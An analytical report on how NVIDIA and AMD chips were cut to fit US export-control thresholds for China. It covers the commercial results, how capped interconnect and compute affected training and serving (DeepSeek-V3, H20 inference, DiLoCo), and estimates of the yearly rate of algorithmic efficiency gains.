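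AMD took the same approach with the MI308, a reduced MI300X that kept the large, fast memory. The MI300X has a TPP of about 20,900. AMD has not published enough about the MI308 to calculate its TPP exactly, but the chip needed no licence before April 2025, so its TPP must have been under 4,800. AMD must therefore have removed at least 77% of the MI300X's computing rate.

NVIDIA made a much smaller cut for the RTX 4090D, a gaming card it launched in China in December 2023. It turned off 14 of the ordinary RTX 4090's 128 processing blocks, which lowered the TPP from about 5,285 to about 4,708. The density test did not apply because it covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres.

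### Just under the line

With a numerical threshold, a tiny difference in performance can change which rules apply to a chip. In 2024, a seller could export a chip with the H20's die and a TPP of 2,399 to China without notifying BIS, but at 2,400 it had to notify BIS and wait for an answer. Buyers pay for speed, and a maker gains no legal benefit from staying well below the threshold, so the best-selling legal design will usually be just under it.

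| Chip | Made from | What NVIDIA cut | Result | Threshold | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Links | 464 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 23% |
| H800 | H100 | Links | 528 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 12% |
| RTX 4090D | RTX 4090 | Computing rate | TPP 4,708 | 4,800 | 1.9% |
| H20 | H100 | Computing rate | TPP 2,368 | 2,400 | 1.3% |
| RTX 6000D | RTX PRO 6000 | Memory bandwidth | 1,398 GB/s | 1,400 GB/s (reported) | 0.1% |

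The last row is a workstation card from 2025. Reuters reported its memory bandwidth that August, four months after the government's letters had reportedly set a limit of 1,400 GB/s. The margins get smaller down the table, which may be partly because designers have to remove links in steps of 50 GB/s but can set a computing or memory rate to almost any value with small changes in clock speed.

A wider margin below the threshold would not have protected these chips for longer. The A800 had the widest margin of the five, yet it came under export restrictions within a year. NVIDIA had reduced only what the rule measured. The government then restricted a quantity that NVIDIA had not reduced, which was computing rate for the A800 and memory bandwidth for the H20.

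The H20 also far exceeded the new limits. Its links to other chips and its host connection together use about 1,028 GB/s. If the reported ceiling of 1,700 GB/s for memory and connections combined is correct, that leaves 672 GB/s for memory, about a sixth of the H20's memory bandwidth. To keep selling the chip, NVIDIA would have had to reduce its performance a second time. Instead it turned to the RTX 6000D, which uses the cheaper memory found in graphics cards and has no fast chip-to-chip links.

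### How the caps work

NVIDIA's statement that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test closely follows the wording of the 2022 rule, which covered chips "having or being programmable to have" a transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more. A cap that the owner could lift by changing a setting would not have taken the A800 outside the rule. NVIDIA was therefore giving a legal assurance, and it had strong reason to make it firm. The statement leaves open whether NVIDIA itself could raise the speed with firmware that only it can sign.

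It is not publicly known whether fuses, packaging or firmware enforce the cap on the A800 or any other chip in the table. HotHardware guessed that NVIDIA used a lock like the one that slowed cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards, but had no evidence. NVIDIA produced the A800 too quickly to have designed new silicon, but it could have used any of the three methods, since a maker can apply each of them late in production.

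The H20 has 78 active processing blocks, compared with the H100's 132. Turning off 54 of the H100's blocks and changing nothing else would leave about 585 trillion operations per second, but the H20 performs 148 trillion. Most of the remaining fourfold reduction must therefore come from slower arithmetic inside the active blocks. Either fuses or firmware could impose that limit, and NVIDIA has not explained which it used.

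Nobody appears to have publicly shown an A800 running at 600 GB/s or an H20 matching the H100's computing rate. This is weak evidence that the caps are hard to remove, because a company that had removed one would have good reason to keep quiet. The laboratory tests under the January 2026 rule won't settle the question either, because the text BIS added to the regulations does not require the laboratory to determine whether software could later raise a chip's speeds.

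### The A800 and H800 after October 2023

NVIDIA could sell the A800 in China without a licence for less than a year, and the H800 for about seven months. Customers kept using the chips it had already delivered. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on H800s in 2024, when it could no longer legally buy more without a licence.

Unsold stock did NVIDIA little harm in 2023. The company told investors that the sudden licence requirement would have no meaningful effect on its near-term results because demand elsewhere was strong. NVIDIA also sells a version of the A800 with 40 gigabytes of memory and its own fan, the A800 40GB Active, for workstations in North America, Europe and elsewhere. It has not disclosed whether the processors came from stock intended for China. The card's links still run at 400 GB/s, a limit chosen to comply with a part of the American rule on exports to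 China that has since been deleted.

The cap on link speed matters little to a workstation buyer. A workstation usually holds one or two cards, so the links between them matter less than in a large cluster, and the capped chip does arithmetic as fast as the A100. The resale value of a capped chip therefore depends on which specification the maker reduced.

### The stranded H20s

The H20 was much harder to sell outside China, where customers could buy an H100 with more than six times the computing rate. When the licence requirement arrived on 9 April 2025, NVIDIA had no grace period to clear its stock. It recorded a charge of $4.538 billion for surplus H20s and for commitments to buy parts and manufacturing for more of them (NVIDIA, 2025). The charge nearly equalled the $4.6 billion of H20s it had sold earlier that quarter. It also cut NVIDIA's gross margin, the share of revenue left after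 production costs, from 71.3% to 61.0%.

NVIDIA also reported $2.5 billion of H20 revenue that it could not ship that quarter, and predicted that it would lose about $8 billion in the next. Both figures count sales NVIDIA expected to make, so they are less certain than the charge.

The charge was based on an estimate of what the stock would be worth. In April NVIDIA had warned of up to $5.5 billion, but it was able to reuse some of the materials. In May it told investors on its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* that the H20 "does not have a market outside of China". The following quarter it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the charge. NVIDIA was publicly arguing against the controls at the time and had an interest in describing the stock as worthless, so its accounts, for which it answers to securities regulators, deserve more weight than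 its descriptions of the stock.

Even so, most of the H20s did not sell quickly. The US government began granting licences in August 2025 in return for a promised 15% of the revenue, but NVIDIA reported H20 sales of only about $50 million in the quarter to October.

AMD faced smaller charges and fared somewhat better. In 2025 it estimated its charges for the MI308 at about $800 million. In the last quarter of that year, it sold roughly $390 million of the chips to China under licence and reversed $360 million of its earlier write-down. Both companies' unsold stock regained some value because officials eased the restrictions, not because the chips had changed.

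Changes to the thresholds have affected the RTX 4090D less. The threshold of 4,800 that it was built to fit is still in force, and its combined memory and host-connection bandwidth, about 1,070 GB/s, is below the limits in the 2025 letters.

### A faster chip becomes available

In January 2026 the government became willing to license the H200, which computes 6.7 times as fast as the H20. An H20 that a Chinese company had installed two years earlier has a die of the same design and size as the H200's, but its computing rate remains capped.

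The H20 also meets the new review policy's limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, but the condition about American sales is an obstacle. BIS lists commercial availability in the United States as a requirement only in the rule's summary, not in the amended regulations. A chip made only for China is excluded because sales there are limited to half the American total, which for such a chip is zero.

The rules are less clear about a slower model that a company launched after January 2026 and sold in both countries. The summary excludes it, but under the amended text it might qualify once it had American customers, and the company would have to sell two in the United States for every one it sent to China. Few American buyers would want a deliberately slowed chip unless it was cheap.

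In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, IAPS, a policy institute that studies AI, infers that officials will approve only the H200 and AMD's MI325X, because the tariff accompanying the policy applies only to those two chips. It estimates that the rule on American sales would initially allow exports equivalent to about 900,000 H200s, or roughly two years of China's own production. The institute also warns that BIS would have almost no leverage over these chips after delivery, because an H200 has no "kill-switch". The policy thus dropped fixed performance limits below the H200's level and did not replace them with updatable ones.

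### What Chinese buyers and authorities did

To sell the H20 in China, NVIDIA needed Chinese acceptance as well as American permission. In July 2025, the same month NVIDIA announced that H20 licences were coming, China's internet regulator summoned the company over possible "backdoor" risks in its chips, according to a timeline in Caixin's *U.S. Eases Restrictions on Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China* (2026). NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors. The suspicion matters for any limit that the maker can change after sale, because the Chinese owner would have to accept a chip that an American company can adjust remotely.

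Fitting the American thresholds also brought NVIDIA legal trouble in China. US controls had required the company to degrade its products for the Chinese market, and Chinese antitrust regulators made preliminary findings about its compliance with those controls, according to a summary of NVIDIA's annual report (Game Industry Library, 2026). NVIDIA listed possible financial penalties and restrictions on its business among the risks.

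The RTX 6000D also sold poorly. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) attributes the lack of interest to Chinese firms' hope that Washington would soon allow something better. The *Financial Times* reported at the time that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop testing and ordering the card. Both explanations may be true, and sales figures can't distinguish buyers who didn't want a capped chip from those forbidden to buy it.

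NVIDIA had not slowed the H200 down to fit a threshold. The United States granted the first licences to sell the chip to China in February 2026, for small amounts. By May it had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but each purchase also needed approval from China's economic planning agency. NVIDIA had still earned nothing from the licences and did not know whether China would allow any imports.

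ByteDance and Tencent received the first sizeable deliveries in August, roughly 10,000 H200s each, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Ten thousand H200s have the same peak computing rate as about 67,000 H20s. Each company's American licence allowed up to 100,000 H200s, but Beijing wanted most of them to stay off the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

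By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese processors for running finished models. The H200s were stranded much as the H20s had been, but this time by Beijing's import policy. The American threshold had moved in the H200's favour, and the chip had no special cap.

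Demand from Chinese companies for American chips remained strong, judging by prices that one person described to a reporter. On the unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

On 17 November NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October. That would be $4,000 for each of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, far below any plausible price, so the quarter's sales cannot account for most of that stock. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.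 Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) says NVIDIA chose to stop in order to avoid provoking Washington further, but also quotes Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise, who thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry.

These sales histories can't show whether the caps slowed Chinese AI, because there is no group of similar companies that bought uncapped chips in the same years to compare against. The capped chips were also not the only ones in use. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, possibly in data centres abroad. A company that owns H20s may therefore have trained a strong model mostly on other chips.

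Chinese buyers have meanwhile turned to another product that fits the American rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, at about $11,400 each, according to the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). They plan to use the cards mainly to run finished models. The total probably exaggerates demand. NVIDIA reportedly warned its partners that they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they asked for, which gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. Commercial deliveries are due to begin in the first quarter of 2027.

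## Measured performance of chips with capped interconnect or compute

The H800's links run at 400 GB/s and the H100's at 900 GB/s. Each training step involves both computation and communication, which a chip can often do at the same time, so slower links lengthen the step only when the chip has to wait for data. Training a model on an H800 therefore doesn't necessarily take more than twice as long as on an H100.

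Suppose that a step needs one second of computing, and that each chip exchanges 360 GB with other chips, counting both directions. The exchange takes 0.4 seconds at 900 GB/s and 0.9 seconds at 400 GB/s. The length of the whole step depends on how much of that time the software can hide behind the computing:

| Data per step | Communication hidden | Step at 900 GB/s | Step at 400 GB/s | Extra time |
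|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 GB | None | 1.4 s | 1.9 s | 36% |
| 360 GB | Half | 1.2 s | 1.45 s | 21% |
| 360 GB | As much as possible | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | None |
| 720 GB | As much as possible | 1.0 s | 1.8 s | 80% |

If communication overlaps perfectly with computing, the capped links cause no slowdown until each second of computing produces more than 400 GB of traffic. Above that, the developer can avoid a slowdown only by sending less data, not by changing the schedule.

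How much communication time a developer can hide behind computation depends on how the software divides the model. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each large multiplication and must combine their results before the next one can start, which leaves little computation to do during the exchange. Exchanging corrections between copies of a model is easier to hide, because a chip can send the corrections for one layer while it computes those for another.

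### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives an unusually full account of training on chips with capped interconnect. V3 is a "mixture of experts" model, in which most of the weights belong to small sub-networks called experts and each token (a word or word fragment) passes through only a few of them. It has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, including 2.664 million for the main run, which lasted about 54 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost comes to $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs.

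Sending tokens to experts on other chips produces heavy traffic. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers and found that communication took about as long as computing. If the two had not overlapped, the chips would have spent roughly half their time waiting.

To deal with this, DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that feeds batches of data through the model from both ends, so that the chips can process one batch while sending data for another. They limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the network once for each server it needs, and the faster links inside the server then pass it on to the right chips. They did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which halved the data sent out to the experts, although the results came back in 16 bits. In trials on two smaller models, the 8-bit arithmetic changed the loss, a measure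 of prediction error, by less than 0.25%. They also avoided tensor parallelism during training.

Not all of these choices were responses to the export cap. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) attribute the avoidance of tensor parallelism directly to the H800's limited links. The four-server rule, however, mainly reduces traffic between servers, where each chip has a network card that carries 50 GB/s in each direction. The cap did not slow those cards. The links inside each server achieve about 160 GB/s each way in practice, enough to pass each token to an average of 3.2 experts per server without becoming the bottleneck. V3 uses eight experts per token, an average of only two per server when spread across four servers, so even the capped links had spare capacity for this traffic. The 8-bit arithmetic would also have been useful on an H100.

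### What the adaptation cost

V3 was trained successfully under the cap, but working around it took extra memory and processing capacity. DualPipe needs two copies of the weights, and the communication software occupies 20 of the H800's 132 processing blocks. Freeing all 20 would give the chip 18% more blocks for arithmetic, but the cap accounts for only part of that loss. Much of those blocks' work is moving data between the network and the links, and an uncapped chip would also need some blocks for communication. The chips also stood idle for about two seconds of each 20-second step because the model's layers were spread along a chain of chips, and those at one end had to wait for work from the other. Tensor parallelism on faster links might have allowed a shorter chain with less waiting, though it also causes delays.

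Zhao and colleagues put the H800s' useful work at about 43% of their peak 16-bit rate. This somewhat overstates utilization, because V3 did most of its arithmetic in 8 bits, for which the peak rate is twice as high. The measurement comes from a comparison of two network layouts, both built from H800s. DeepSeek published no comparison with the same model trained on as many H100s, with software tuned to them, which would be needed to measure how much the cap slowed training.

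The figures also come from a company that benefits from looking efficient, but they are consistent. At the reported speed of 273 billion tokens a day, processing 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days. The cap may have hurt other H800 buyers more than this single training run by an exceptionally skilled team suggests, because they had to write similar software or do without it.

That difference has probably shrunk, because DeepSeek published its code for communication and 8-bit arithmetic. Engineers have to solve such a problem only once, and the cap stays the same for every later run. The number of chips may have been a more lasting constraint. Zhao and colleagues report that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that DeepSeek deployed just over two thousand because of policy and regulatory constraints.

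By 2026 DeepSeek had dropped the four-server rule. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that divides the experts into small groups and starts computing on each group as soon as its data arrives, while the next group's data is still on the way. Computing within a layer now takes longer than communication, so the engineers could hide the latter almost completely. They also give the ratio at which this stops working. The larger V4 model does 6,144 operations for every byte it sends to or from an expert, so the link speed a chip needs is its computing rate divided by 6,144. At peak 8-bit rates:

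```
H100 and H800:  1,979 trillion ÷ 6,144  =  322 GB/s each way
H20:              296 trillion ÷ 6,144  =   48 GB/s each way
```

The H100's links supply 450 GB/s each way and the H800's supply 200, so the cap would still limit an H800 computing at its peak rate. But chips rarely reach that rate, and at half of it the H800 would need 161 GB/s, about what its links deliver. A cap on arithmetic also reduces the bandwidth a chip needs, and an ordinary network card would be enough for the H20. DeepSeek may have trained V4 on faster chips than the H800, in which case better hardware could partly explain why it no longer needed the rule.

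Simulations suggest that the benefit of faster links levels off. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) took a record of a DeepSeek model running on 256 chips and recalculated it for other networks. With links of 300 GB/s among groups of four chips, 53% of the communication overlapped with computing. The share rose to 79% at 1,800 GB/s among groups of 32, and only to 81% at 3,600 GB/s among groups of 128. The range from 400 to 900 GB/s lies between the first two speeds, where the share was still rising substantially. But the simulation also changed the group size and the outside network, so it can't isolate the effect of the cap.

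Other software gives a much worse result. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated the smaller V4 model answering requests in 192 configurations, and communication accounted for 95.6% of the average time. The slowest configuration took about twenty times as long as the fastest. Link speed therefore matters a great deal to an operator whose software overlaps little of the traffic with computation, and the effect of a cap measured at DeepSeek may not apply elsewhere.

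### The H20: slow to train, quick to write

The H20 has fast links and slow arithmetic, and researchers have compared it directly with a chip that has the H100's full computing rate for AI. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL-Hex*, measured the cost per token on H20s and H800s for models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. They assumed rents of $1.85 an hour for an H20 and $5.28 for an H800. Generating text was 2.72 times cheaper on the H20, while training was 3.12 times cheaper on the H800. Taking out the difference in rent gives the speed of one H20 relative to one H800:

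```
generating text:  2.72 × (1.85 ÷ 5.28)  =  0.95
training:         (1.85 ÷ 5.28) ÷ 3.12  =  0.11
```

It would therefore take about nine H20s to train as fast as one H800, although the H800's peak computing rate is only 6.7 times the H20's. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from dividing the work among more chips, which Yan and colleagues also found to be a problem. The two chips were almost equal at generating text.

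The reason is that generating text depends mainly on memory bandwidth. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, calculated that a large DeepSeek model serving 64 requests at once does about 11 operations for each byte it reads. Even with memory bandwidth fully used, the H20 would use about 15% of its 8-bit arithmetic capacity and the H100 less than 2%, so nearly all of the capacity that NVIDIA removed would have gone unused. Liu derived these figures mostly from specifications, but they are consistent with the measurements by Yan and colleagues.

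The H20 does worse at reading a prompt, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens together and does far more arithmetic per byte. It also does worse when a server handles many users at once. In LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), engineers at the Chinese company Ant Group reported that a server with eight H20s read 16,500 tokens a second and wrote 5,700. An H100 server in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) read 52,300 and wrote 22,300, three to four times as many. The H100 test used prompts half as long, which are easier to process, so the gap would probably be smaller with prompts of equal length.

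Later software has got much more out of the same chip. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports tests of H20s running a model with 1.6 trillion weights. For a single user, a server with the 141-gigabyte version of the chip generated up to 271 tokens a second. The best reported figure for the B300, a much newer NVIDIA chip, was 384, or 1.42 times as many. At the bit lengths used, the B300 has about 46 times the H20's peak computing rate but only 1.67 times its memory bandwidth.

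Serving one user at a time favours the H20 most. Reading a million-token prompt took 43.7 seconds, even with four servers working together. But the engineers also raised output under a heavier load of 32 requests per chip, from 320 to 703 tokens a second per chip. They did this partly by storing the experts' weights in 4 bits, which saves memory and reduces the data to be read, even though the H20 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. They also improved a technique they were already using, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens for the large model to check together. This reduces memory reads but requires extra arithmetic. The 2.2-fold gain is relative to the engineers' own earlier configuration, so it partly reflects how well that one was tuned.

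### When generating text became part of training

When BIS wrote the 2023 rule, the main concern was training, and the H20's cap suited that concern well. Reasoning models, which became prominent from late 2024, made generating text more important. They write out a long chain of working before they answer, so each question requires much more generated text. Developers also train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Much of the computation in this training goes into generating the attempts.

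In one test of such a system, *OrchestrRL* (2026) used 40 of 72 H800s to generate text and 32 to update the weights. The two jobs can run on different chips, and *RollArt* (2025) describes a typical arrangement with H800s for training and H20s for generating text. Yan and colleagues compared three sets of chips that cost about the same to rent: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, or 24 of each. The mixed set finished 1.49 to 2.67 times as fast as the others.

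These chips can be in separate buildings. *StreamRL* (2025) moved the generating half to 32 H20s in a separate cloud cluster and got 23% to 31% more work for the same hardware cost. The two clusters had to communicate only when the training half sent out new weights. Even for a model with 72 billion weights, sending them over a dedicated 10 GB/s line took less than ten seconds, under 2% of each round's time.

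All these tests used small or medium-sized models, and a developer still needs fast arithmetic for the initial training on trillions of tokens. But the H20 became more useful as generating text became a larger share of the work. The cap still restricted arithmetic speed, as BIS had intended, but more of the work now depended on memory bandwidth, which NVIDIA had increased. The government's reported limit on memory bandwidth in April 2025 addressed this for new sales, but not for the H20s already in China.

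### Training with infrequent communication

Other research reduces how much groups of chips need to communicate. When several groups each train a copy of a model, they ordinarily combine their corrections after every step. DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets each group train alone for many steps on its own share of the data. The groups then average the changes in their weights since the round began and apply that average to a shared copy, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds. Each group starts the next round from that copy.

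If the groups communicate every 100 steps, the total traffic falls by a factor of 100. The peak doesn't fall, as *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) points out, because each exchange still involves the whole model. A variant called Streaming DiLoCo solves this by sending the model in pieces at different times while training continues. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with two bytes per weight and steps of 20 seconds, each group would have to send roughly this much:

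```
one full exchange:                671 billion × 2 bytes  =  1,342 GB
every step:                       1,342 ÷ 20             =  67 GB/s
every 100 steps, on average:      1,342 ÷ 2,000          =  0.67 GB/s
in 50 pieces, one step for each:  26.8 ÷ 20              =  1.3 GB/s at peak
```

This example illustrates the traffic and does not show that the method works equally well at that size. The 2023 experiments used models of at most 400 million weights, and later ones reached billions. Taking more steps between exchanges reduces traffic, but *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that it also makes the results worse, because the copies drift apart and their average becomes a poorer guide to what ordinary training would have done.

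Recent measurements disagree about how large the penalty is. In *AutoLoCo* (2026), ordinary training reached a loss of 2.723 on text held back for testing, compared with 2.802 for DiLoCo. At the higher loss, the model gives the correct next token about 8% less probability on average. AutoLoCo, which adjusts the time between exchanges during training, needed 73 exchanges where DiLoCo needed 100, and lowered the loss to 2.784, closing less than a quarter of the gap. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo* reports performance comparable to ordinary training on tests of finished models, including mixture-of-experts models. The two findings are compatible because test scores can hide a small difference in loss. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact average with approximate mixing of weights between groups, and its results are comparable to DiLoCo's or closely match them.

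Google has reasons unrelated to export rules to develop such methods. In ordinary training, one failed chip can stop the whole system. *Decoupled DiLoCo* lets the other groups of chips keep working, and in a simulation with 2.4 million chips it raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 86%. American companies that face no cap on interconnect are therefore likely to keep improving techniques that also help companies limited to capped chips.

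How much DiLoCo offsets an interconnect cap depends on which links the cap slows. The A800 and H800 had slow links between chips in the same server. DiLoCo does little to offset these, because each group of chips must still hold a complete copy of the model, and a large model has to be split among many chips that exchange data within every training step. A developer with H800s would still need something like DeepSeek's software inside each group, but could then join distant groups over low-bandwidth connections.

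This research would do much more to weaken a cap on the links leading out of a group. A single 50 GB/s network card has about 75 times the bandwidth needed for the average traffic in the example, so a regulator would have to limit the whole group to less than about 0.7 GB/s to interfere with it. Such a limit would barely affect ordinary text services, since the H100 server's 22,300 tokens a second amount to roughly a tenth of a megabyte. But a developer could respond by waiting 200 steps between exchanges instead of 100, which would halve the traffic. The finished model would then lose some quality, but the loss would shrink with each improvement in the method.

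## Estimates of how fast AI training needs less compute

DiLoCo and DeepSeek's software reduce or hide the traffic between chips. Other improvements reduce the amount of arithmetic that training needs, on both capped and uncapped chips. Researchers' central estimates of this reduction range from twofold to sixtyfold a year.

The usual measure is the halving time, *h*: how long it takes for the computation needed to reach a fixed capability to fall by half. With *t* and *h* both in years:

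```
computation needed after t years  =  original computation ÷ 2^(t/h)
effective compute after t years   =  physical computation × 2^(t/h)
```

If the compute needed to train a given model halves every eight months, it halves three times in two years. A model that took 8,000 chips to train would then take 1,000. The formula assumes that efficiency improves at a steady rate and by the same factor for small and large training runs. Both assumptions are doubtful, especially the second.

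### The eight-month estimate

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues ran a regression on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. For each model they had the publication date, the number of weights, the amount of training text and the error in predicting standard test passages. They fitted an equation in which error falls as the model and its training data grow, and in which each unit of size and data counts for more every year. The improvement in later models that size and data didn't explain gave the rate of progress. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. They tested about 90 versions of the equation, and the ten that predicted best gave a similar median but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

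Developers adopted better methods and bigger budgets at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues never observed a gain that large in their data. They also warned that their work gives no compelling evidence that very small models can match much larger ones by using every modern method.

Anson Ho, the study's lead author, returned to the figure in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. With updated data, the interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. He also accepts the criticism that the original equation assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Correcting for that could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

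### Estimates from test scores

More recent studies measure capability by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. To find out how much capability extra computation buys by itself, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Within a family the training recipe is the same, so differences in score should come from computation. On average, multiplying the computation by *e* (about 2.7) raised capability by 0.168 units. The leading models were gaining 0.297 units a year that extra computation did not explain:

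```
0.297 ÷ 0.168  =  1.77
e^1.77         =  5.9, or about sixfold a year
```

The estimate depends heavily on those twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and nobody has explained the difference. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a related method, which measures a model's capability by how long the tasks it can complete take a person, and estimates about 3.5-fold a year.

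A third method tracks how the least training compute used to reach a fixed score falls over time. Aaron Scher used it in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher picked a score on an index of ten benchmarks and listed each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier one. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly rate of decline. Repeating this at other scores, for models from 2023 to 2025, gave a median reduction of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold.

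The slopes behind those averages range from twofold a year at one score to 30,000-fold at another. The first model to reach the score with the 30,000-fold slope was Grok 3, which had used an enormous amount of computation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, by the available estimates. In the fitted line, that difference in computation counts as a week's progress. To address this, Scher leaves out one model at a time in the full analysis, and most of the slopes stay steep. Scher's overall guess is twentyfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

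Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba lend some support to the high estimates. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on tests, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for training falls roughly fortyfold a year, but Scher chose this pair partly because both models were unusually efficient.

### Gains that grow with scale

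Regressions can't identify which inventions produced the gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated this with ablation experiments, removing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements they removed had each reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together saved only a factor of 7.9 because their effects overlap. Even with generous allowances for improvements they did not test, the total for small models stayed below a factor of 100.

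To explain the rest, they trained models of different sizes and compared how quickly each design improved with more computation. The large gains came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale. One was the replacement of LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a correction in 2022 to the way developers divide computation between a bigger model and more training data. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both to a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023:

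```
LSTM to transformer           352
model size and data balance   × 3.7
everything else               × 2.6
total                         about 3,360 (from unrounded figures)
```

The estimated gain in training efficiency averages 2.1-fold a year over eleven years, so the compute needed halves about every 11 months. For a training run of 10^16 operations, the total gain could be as little as twentyfold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

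The largest models in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the researchers extended the trend to about 100,000 times the computation used in the biggest LSTM runs. The study also stops in 2023 and includes no experiments on training data. But it gives a plausible reason why the regressions show such fast progress. If developers adopt the transformer once and then spend more every year, a regression records new progress each year, even if nobody invents anything. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore rejects the usual model, in which algorithms multiply the value of any amount of computation. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only if the developer has enough computation to exploit them.

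This matters for chip caps. The earlier comparison of a capped buyer and a leading developer gave both the same efficiency gain, *a*. If the gain grows with scale, a buyer confined to small training runs gets a smaller *a*, and the cap sets it back further than the chip's specifications suggest. However, capped chips have not confined the largest buyers to small runs. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per active weight per token:

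```
DeepSeek-V3:  6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion  =  3.3 × 10^24
```

That is about 250 times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3,360-fold gain. Universities and small companies would bear most of the loss, but cost might have limited them to small runs anyway.

### Why the figures disagree

Two recent summaries of the evidence give very different estimates. In the February essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The group's *AI software progress* page lists work up to September 2026 but no newer study of the overall rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four earlier estimates, including one for image recognition, and gets about 2.5-fold a year.

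| Source | Data | Method | Reduction per year | Halving time | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 models, 2012–2023 | Regression on prediction error | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 95%: 4.5 to 14.3 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | Combined score, minus the effect of computation | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 1- to 50-fold across model families |
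| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families | Length of tasks completed | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 95%: 2- to 40-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments on small models | Ablation and extrapolation | 2.1-fold | 11 months | No overall interval |
| MIRI | Models from 2023–2025 | Cheapest model at each score | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months | 80%: 2- to 200-fold |
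| Epoch AI | Earlier studies | Personal judgement | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 80%: 2- to 50-fold |
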